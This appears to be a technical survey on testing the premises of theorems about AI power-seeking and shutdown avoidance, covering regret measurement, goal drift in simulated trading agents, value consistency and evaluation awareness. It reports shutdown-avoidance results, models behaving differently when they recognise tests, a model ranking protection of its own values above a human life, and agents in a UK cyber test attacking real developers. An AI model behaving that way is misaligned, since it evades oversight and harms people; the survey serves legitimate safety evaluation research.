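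The general theorem compares the long-run outcomes that remain possible after each of two choices. If the outcomes possible after the first choice include a copy of those possible after the second, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first choice as the second. The result about shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so early rewards don't affect what they maximise. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so shutdown is a single long-run outcome, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in many different states.

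"Most" in this theorem is a count, so it doesn't give the probability that a developer will pick one of those reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

The theorem also identifies the best choice but not how much better it is. Suppose staying on is worth 1.00 to an agent and shutting down is worth 0.97. An optimal agent stays on, but an agent with 5 percent regret could shut down every time. If shutting down were worth only 0.20, the same agent could choose it at most about 6 percent of the time, because choosing it more often would raise its regret above 5 percent. A tester who measures small but nonzero regret therefore has to compare it with the gap in value between the two choices.

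### Retargetability in place of optimality

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes an adjustable input and produces a decision, such as training that turns a reward function into a policy. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single rearrangement turns every input that favors A into one that favors B. Then, among all the rearrangements of any input, at least as many favor B as favor A. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same input twice, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

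Retargetable procedures don't have to maximise anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1, and keeps him alive for the other five. A procedure that picks an ending at random also qualifies, because Pac-Man survives two times in three, while one that always picks the ghost does not. Retargetability is much easier to satisfy than optimality, but it supports a weaker concern. An agent that picks endings at random tends to avoid shutdown in the theorem's sense, but it won't adapt its behaviour to stop someone who tries to switch it off.

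A procedure's behavior also depends on which outcomes it can be redirected between. The hero of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose he dies unless he starts by climbing down. A procedure that is retargetable only across first moves will usually pick one of the other four and die, whereas one that is retargetable across later outcomes will usually climb down, because survival leads to more possible outcomes.

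Turner and Tadepalli point out that a weak learning algorithm can fail the premise. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, can't train an agent to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for collecting items can't send the agent elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more effectively, is probably retargetable, meaning that changing those rewards can change where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that trained agents will then tend to seek power.

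Retargetability is a property of the training process, so a tester can't establish it by observing one trained model. The direct test is to train several copies with the rewards rearranged and check whether the outcome changes accordingly. This is practical for small game-playing agents but very expensive for a large language model. A cheaper test treats the instruction in the prompt as the adjustable input and rearranges the goals it describes. This covers only goals stated in a prompt, so it wouldn't show whether different training would have given the model different goals.

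### What low regret implies about an agent's knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent's regret is low enough across a wide range of goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. By "model" they mean the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change.

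Goals consist of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The estimate P̂ recovered from its choices then satisfies

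|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Testing on deeper goals can make up for higher regret. The theorem gives the same error limit for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate on goals of depth 501 as for a perfect agent at depth 51. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 51 has an error limit of about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens. When the regret δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

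The proof recovers P by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a lever might open a door 70 percent of the time. The tester asks the agent to commit to either at most k openings in 50 pulls or more than k, and the agent succeeds if the result it chose occurs. A competent agent chooses "more" when k is 30 and "at most" when k is 40. It switches at about k = 35, which gives an estimate of 35/50 = 0.7. With a failure rate of 0.3, the agent could choose wrongly at k = 34, where the two results have chances of 57 and 43 percent. It couldn't choose wrongly at 30 or 40, where one result is more than ten times as likely as the other.

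Success at one-step tasks doesn't show that an agent has a world model, though it may have one. An agent that must reach its goal with its next action needs to know only which action is more likely to work, so it will make the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such goals places no limits on the transition probabilities.

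The original theorem also assumes a deterministic policy, which excludes a language model that samples its answers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to random policies and to agents that see only part of the environment. The partial-view case still requires goals about the true state. If the goals are defined only by what the agent sees, and every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

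Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when the premise fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some agents more experience than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the formula put no limit on the model's error. But the agents had low average regret, and a simplified version of the recovery procedure still produced accurate models, whose average error fell roughly as 1/√n. The conclusion held without the premise in this small environment, but the theorem doesn't explain why, so the result needs repeating in larger environments before anyone relies on it.

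### Solving the environment exactly

The most direct way to measure regret is to compute the best policy and compare the model with it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of square grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with walls ranging from none to a full maze. They used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest paths. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each, stopping each run once the model had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path required.

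The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. It was 100 percent with no walls and 66.6 percent in full mazes. Even in a setting this simple, whether the model is near-optimal depends on the size and layout of the grid.

Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, but adding irrelevant objects did. When the map contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short paths, it picked up the useless key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of those runs and in 75.5 percent of runs without the key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

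To estimate regret, the tester needs to know how much a bad move lowers the expected return, as well as the share of moves that are optimal. In an open grid, a wrong step only adds a short detour. On the maps with a useless key, the model reached the goal 98.9 percent of the time even though only 97.2 percent of its moves were optimal. When mistakes can't be undone, they compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and the model fails each one independently 1 percent of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the best policy always succeeds, the model's regret is about 63 percent. To keep regret to 10 percent, it would have to fail only about one step in a thousand.

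Some of the model's errors may come from a faulty internal map. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map encoded in the model's activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. This figure has no chance baseline, which could be high because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. If a faulty map does explain these errors, the model is closer to optimal by its own beliefs than by the facts. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem also works for an agent that is near-optimal according to its own model of the environment. In that case, the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs about the environment instead of the truth.

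### Comparing with a strong reference

Most environments are too large to solve, so testers often compare the learned policy with a strong algorithm. They usually start with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the expected payoff of always choosing the best option minus the expected payoff of the options the agent chose. Even an ideal learner has some regret because it doesn't know the best option at the start, so researchers compare the agent with algorithms that have proven guarantees on regret. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate, and Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to its current probability of being the best.

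In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model delegated 50 tasks, one at a time, to either of two other agents, one of which was better. Across 30 runs, the bandit algorithm UCB mostly chose the better agent while still trying the other occasionally. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

Average regret over short runs can hide a model's tendency to lock onto the worse agent. Suppose the better agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent, and each run has 50 tasks. A model that locks onto the worse agent in one run out of five loses 10 successes in that run and none in the others, an average of 2 per run. A careful learner that tries the worse agent 10 times in every run and then stops also loses 2. Over 1,000 tasks, the careful learner still loses 2, while the model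 that locks in loses 200 in its bad runs and 40 on average.

Besides measuring regret, researchers count the runs in which an agent abandons the best option for good. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports the suffix failure frequency, which is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best option in the second half. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on bandits, which lowered their regret but made suffix failures more common. The models had learned to commit sooner, which helps on average but leads to high regret when the early evidence is misleading. Prompts matter too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), older models that weren't told to explore often committed early to a poor option, while GPT-4 with explicit instructions had the lowest regret of the models tested.

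When nobody knows the best possible result for a task, comparing a policy with a reference gives only a lower limit on its regret. A model that matches the best available chess program, for example, may still be far from perfect play. Falling short of the reference is therefore evidence that a policy isn't near-optimal, but doing at least as well as the reference isn't good evidence that it is.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

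In a game, the result depends on the opponent, and a model that beats a fixed set of opponents may lose badly to a new one. Game theorists therefore measure exploitability, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines for N players as

e(π) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here uᵢ(π) is player i's average payoff when everyone follows the strategies in π, and the maximum is what player i could get by switching to its best reply while the others keep their strategies. Exploitability is zero exactly when no player can gain by switching, that is, when π is a Nash equilibrium. In small games, a linear program finds the best replies exactly.

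*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured a related quantity, how much an opponent can gain by exploiting a model's choices in matching pennies. Two players each secretly pick a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. If a model picks heads 70 percent of the time in the ordinary game, an opponent who wants to match can always pick heads and win 70 percent of the time instead of 50, a gain of 40 percent. The paper used versions with unequal prizes, where the best mixture isn't always 50–50. It chose the opponent's move using half of a model's replies and scored it on the other half, so the gain couldn't come from fitting noise. The table shows the gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

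| Model | Without a randomiser | With a randomiser | Highest plausible gain with a randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

Every model was exploitable on its own, and access to a randomiser removed most of the opponent's gain, so much of the regret came from difficulty in producing random choices. The last column gives the upper confidence limit for an opponent that knows exactly how often the model picks each side. This limit is above 10 percent for every model except Qwen, so a tester with a 10 percent tolerance could conclude only that Qwen is within it. Even that conclusion would need a new experiment, because this analysis was defined after the replies had been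 read.

Go programs are the best-known example of policies that are strong on average but have a large weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The adversary won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

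KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training games from December 2022. The improved networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against them. One won 56 percent of its games against KataGo's network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs to play at a superhuman level.

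In each of nine rounds, an adversary looked for weaknesses and a copy of KataGo learned to defend against it. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, so its measured regret against those attacks would have been almost zero. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing budget, beat it in 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

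The likely reason is that these programs train by playing against copies of themselves, so they rarely meet positions that a similar player wouldn't create. Their average score reflects the positions that come up in normal play, not the ones an adversary would choose.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Regret can arise because a model lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these causes. Their measure of goal-directedness is

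GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_model is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of an agent acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses all of those abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

They estimated R_able by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. First, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest.

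Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two random blocks average 15 cm in total height, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the model could average 17 cm given how well it measures, but actually averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its regret is 6 percent. Choosing blocks at random gives a regret of 14 percent, so a tester who tolerates 15 percent would accept an agent that ignores the task. Regret figures therefore need a random baseline for comparison.

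"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and ran each one 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when given only that task, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

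The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. The estimate assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one, and that the model understands how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models almost always understood this. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, so the results may not apply to current models.

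An agent with high regret fails the premise of a theorem that assumes low regret, even if it could do better. But the cause of the high regret affects how long that finding will hold. A model that underuses its abilities may do much better with another prompt, so a tester who finds high regret should be slow to conclude that the theorem will never apply to it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

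Another way to divide up errors is by whether the model repeats them. If it makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by putting the same task to a model at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each pass half of a program's tests on average. One always passes the first test and never passes the second, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0 percent. The other passes each test half the time. Its error on each test is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias² and 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 50 percent.

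Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, but a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, with almost the same accuracy. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

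If a model passes a test with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so the incoherence, which is the ratio of the two, is exactly p. A model that improves from passing 10 percent of the time to 90 percent becomes more "incoherent" on that test even though it fails far less. So on the software tasks, a rising share of variance doesn't by itself show that a model is becoming more erratic. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts is better evidence, because accuracy hardly changed.

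Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their tasks had well-defined right answers, so their results are weak evidence about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing. For such models, they expect consistent errors to dominate as capabilities improve. An agent can also pursue one goal clumsily, in which case most of its errors will look like variance.

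A model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task in the same circumstances doesn't have an optimal policy for that task, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good actions. But inconsistent errors are easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, and the variance fell in proportion to the group's size while the bias stayed the same. A system that averages its answers this way can satisfy a regret limit that a single attempt fails. Averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

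### Which theorems need which kind of regret

A policy with low average regret can still have high regret on some goals, but the average limits how many. If average regret is 4 percent, at most 8 percent of goals can have a regret of 50 percent or more, because a larger share would push the average above 4 percent. This limit is enough for a theorem whose conclusion is also an average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves one in which the goals are bets on what will happen after a series of actions. If a policy has low average regret on these bets, it must rarely take the wrong side of a bet that isn't close to 50–50. This conclusion is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues, since the paper also proves that single bets can't reveal the underlying probabilities, even if the policy is optimal.

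| Result | What it needs | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | No regret, or regret smaller than the gap between staying on and shutting down | Solve the environment exactly |
| Turner and Tadepalli | No limit on regret, but a retargetable training process | Retrain with rearranged rewards |
| Richens and colleagues | Regret below a fixed limit on every goal up to a given depth | Search for the worst goal |
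| *What Capable Agents Must Know* | Low average regret over a family of bets | Sample bets at random |

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem isn't in the table because its central premise is that the agent keeps the goal it learned, and regret on known tasks doesn't measure whether it does.

Worst-case premises are the hardest to confirm. The worst goal or opponent that a tester finds gives only a lower limit on the true worst case, so a search can refute the premise but can't establish it. This is less of an obstacle for the proof by Richens and colleagues, which uses only n particular either-or goals out of the huge number of possible ones. A tester who knows those goals can measure regret on each of them, as long as the environment is small enough to compute the best possible result.

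## Testing whether goals stay the same across contexts

An agent can do well on every task a tester tries and still pursue something else in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar assume that even then, the agent's goal is the same in every situation after training. They treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment, including states the agent has never visited.

### What the shutdown theorem needs from a fixed goal

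The proof starts from any goal that makes shutting down the best choice in the new situation. Training puts no limits on the rewards of unseen states, so swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another unseen state gives a goal that fits the training record equally well. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it may be able to return to the other state repeatedly. If it values future rewards enough, the swapped goal makes staying on the better choice. If n states can be swapped in this way, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 4 such states, that is at least 80 percent.

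Repeated visits to a state count only if the agent will still value it on returning. Suppose the agent gives each later step 1 percent less weight than the one before, and can stay in a valued state once it gets there. A state can be used in the swap if it is up to about 460 steps away. If the goal also has a 10 percent chance of changing at each step, and the agent gives no weight to what happens after a change, the limit falls to about 20 steps. If 99 suitable states lie within 460 steps but only 4 lie within 20, the guaranteed share falls from 99 to 80 percent. An agent that doesn't expect its goal to change may avoid shutdown at first and accept it a few steps later, after the goal has changed.

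The theorem's conclusion can still hold if the agent's goal changes between training and the new situation, because the proof assumes that the agent can't return to any training state. An agent that drew a new goal at random on arrival, and then kept it, would avoid shutdown as often as one that kept its training goal. But a goal supplied by the context, such as an instruction, isn't drawn at random, so the theorem doesn't establish how often an agent with that kind of goal would avoid shutdown.

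The tester also has to say beforehand which contexts should make no difference to the goal. Otherwise any goal that varies with context can be rewritten as one fixed goal over states that include the context, such as "cut emissions until a complaint arrives, then make money".

A goal can be stable in one respect and unstable in another, so testers need separate measurements.

| Kind of stability | What the tester changes | Measurement |
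|---|---|---|
| Across wordings and formats | How the model gives its answer | Correlation between the preferences found in two formats, compared with the correlation between repetitions of one format |
| Over a long run | The length of the run and the pressure in it | Distance from the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure |
| From testing to deployment | Signs that the situation is a test | Difference in behaviour between matched situations with and without those signs |

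### Across wordings and formats

Moore, Deshpande and Yang treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value (*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, 2024). Consistency isn't sufficient for having a goal, since the consistent rankings that Zhou and Ackerman elicited hardly affected how well models worked.

Most tests of values use short answers, while people often ask models for long ones. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared the values models express in each. In one of their dilemmas, Emma has a terminal illness and must decide whether to tell her friends on social media. The dataset links telling them to values such as honesty and courage, and keeping quiet to values such as privacy. From each model's choices on 1,360 dilemmas, Nair and Wang estimated how strongly it favoured each of 301 values, using an algorithm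 designed to rate players in team video games. They then asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected its most important values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier counted as stronger.

The preferences from short and long answers were only weakly related. Across five model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the correlation was about 0.2 or lower with lists of 10 arguments. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences raised the correlation only modestly. Lists of 5 arguments also gave noticeably different preferences from lists of 10 or 20. In a limited check on models with about 70 billion parameters, the correlations between short and long answers were even lower.

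Noise explains part of the weak correlation between the preferences in short and long answers. When the same model wrote its long answers several times, the resulting preferences correlated at about 0.4 or less on average. The expected correlation between two noisy measurements of the same thing is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between repetitions. If short answers had a reliability of 0.9 and long answers 0.4, the ceiling would be √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A correlation of 0.2 would then be a third of what a model with one fixed set of values should produce.

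The order of a model's arguments may also be a poor measure of their importance. A model might begin with its most persuasive argument, or give every argument for an action before any against it. The weak correlation therefore shows that at least one of the two methods fails to measure a fixed set of values. It doesn't show which method fails, or that the model's values changed.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared more formats, using 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of open models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, wrote free answers, and filled in a 40-item questionnaire designed to measure human values. Scoring programs converted the results into scores for the strength of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence.

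The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.04 between the questionnaire and free answers. With only ten values, a single model's correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so 0.50 and 0.43 are weak evidence of a shared ranking, and 0.04 is no better than chance.

The middle figures also depend on the scoring program. One program found no values in almost half of the free answers, while another found several values in 96 percent of them. Human readers agreed only moderately about which values a sample of the answers expressed. No configuration had enough scorable answers to meet the standard that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance, so they draw no conclusion about whether ratings and free answers share a profile.

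The results were clearer for comparisons that needed no scoring program. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the models chose the response they had rated higher a median of about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only ten of these configurations passed every reporting standard. The models also strongly preferred their own earlier free answer to the prewritten alternatives, which could come from a stable goal or from a preference for their own writing style.

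### Over a long run

In goal drift experiments, the tester assigns the goal and so does not have to infer it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news about more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, who might argue that higher profits would help pensioners. None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

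Some stocks served the assigned goal and others served the competing one. Arike and colleagues computed the share φ of the available money that the agent put into stocks serving the assigned goal, and compared it with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = max( φ_baseline − φ_pressure, 0 )

If the agent invests 80 percent of its money according to the goal in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

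All four models, released in 2024, drifted. When the assigned goal was profit and the instructions only stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

The score needs a null model because it replaces negative differences with zero before averaging. An agent that never drifts but whose investments vary at random will still get a positive score. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 0.1, that score is about 0.04. The reported scores are far above this, but a score of 0.03 would not be evidence of drift.

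In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily so that it could cut emissions later, and notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including some with a 64-step phase, or more than 90,000 tokens. If the runs were independent, its true failure rate in these settings was probably below about 1.2 percent. Agents generally did worse at selling the stocks they had bought during the temporary phase than at buying the right new ones.

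Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end of a run what its goal was, and another model classified the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. The share of misstated goals closely followed the drift scores, so in this setting an agent's stated goal was a reasonable guide to its actions.

To find the cause of the drift, they replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. In most cases the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They infer that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is already in the context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically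 significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But with ten runs per model, a model that showed no drift could still have a true drift rate of up to 26 percent.

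The researchers then let the older GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its record to newer models, which each continued for ten steps under the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models with reasoning resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version with a temporary goal of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full.

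Several models recognised the right goal in these runs but did not fully act on it. They put new money into profitable stocks and kept the environmental ones they should have sold. A tester who asked them only about their goal would have missed this.

Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve it. Their score also treats inaction as partial drift. At each step it equals

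0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the assigned goal − money serving the competing goal) / total money

so an agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly between the two goals.

Inherited drift also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent was assigned to put insured patients first, while messages pressed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from an older model's drift much better there than in the trading simulation, even though many people would prefer the competing goal. Menon and colleagues think this is most likely because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A test in one environment therefore gives little assurance about another.

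### From testing to deployment

Most preference tests use standalone questions, but deployed models usually make choices in the middle of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same A-or-B questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices between countries in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150.

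They also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

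Exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life, were less stable than the ranking. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap must be noise, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were fixed. Typical errors of a factor of about 1.5 would produce a gap of this size. Each outcome received 980 votes per context, so errors that large are unlikely for most pairs. But the method sets the score of "no change" to zero, and a rate is unstable when it is calculated by dividing by a score close to zero.

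Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a question asked on its own is itself a context, and often an unusual one. This matters much more for a theorem that uses the strength of preferences than for one that needs only a rough ranking.

Tests also differ from deployment because a model may recognise them. This evaluation awareness could undermine every kind of premise check. A model that recognises the Allais paradox can give consistent answers, and one that notices it has been asked for the probabilities of both rain and no rain can make them add up to 1. A model that expects to be graded may work harder, or less hard, than it would for a user.

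Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of test situations and never violates the premise in those, but violates it 5 percent of the time when it sees no sign of a test. The tester will measure a violation rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. If 300 trials show no violations, only 30 of them provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the violation rate there is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

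Developers look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting these remarks gives only a lower limit on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In November 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the system card of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how the newer model behaves in use than the same score would be for the older one.

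Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would elsewhere. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes reasoning in which an agent judged that a website was probably real, yet apparently treated the developers it found there as part of the test. Such an agent may harm people because it thinks they are fictional.

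AISI examined that explanation by replaying the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So belief in a fictional target can't be the whole explanation, unless the model disbelieved what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to deployment.

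The replay is a useful model for other tests because it changes one sign that the situation is real and keeps everything else the same. A premise check could likewise present each item with and without signs of a test, then run an equivalence test on the difference in violation rates. The result would cover only the signs that the tester thought to change. More realistic tasks also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow their intended goals as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) counts misaligned behaviour on 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Records of ordinary use would avoid signs of a test more completely, but they rarely contain the situations that matter most to a shutdown theorem.

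### Drift or a stable higher-level goal

An agent that abandons its assigned goal may still have a stable goal of another kind. For example, an agent that always follows the latest instruction will switch from cutting emissions to pursuing profits when its user tells it to. Its drift score will rise although its underlying rule hasn't changed. Similarly, a model that writes what it thinks the user wants will express different values in a Reddit post and a news article. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

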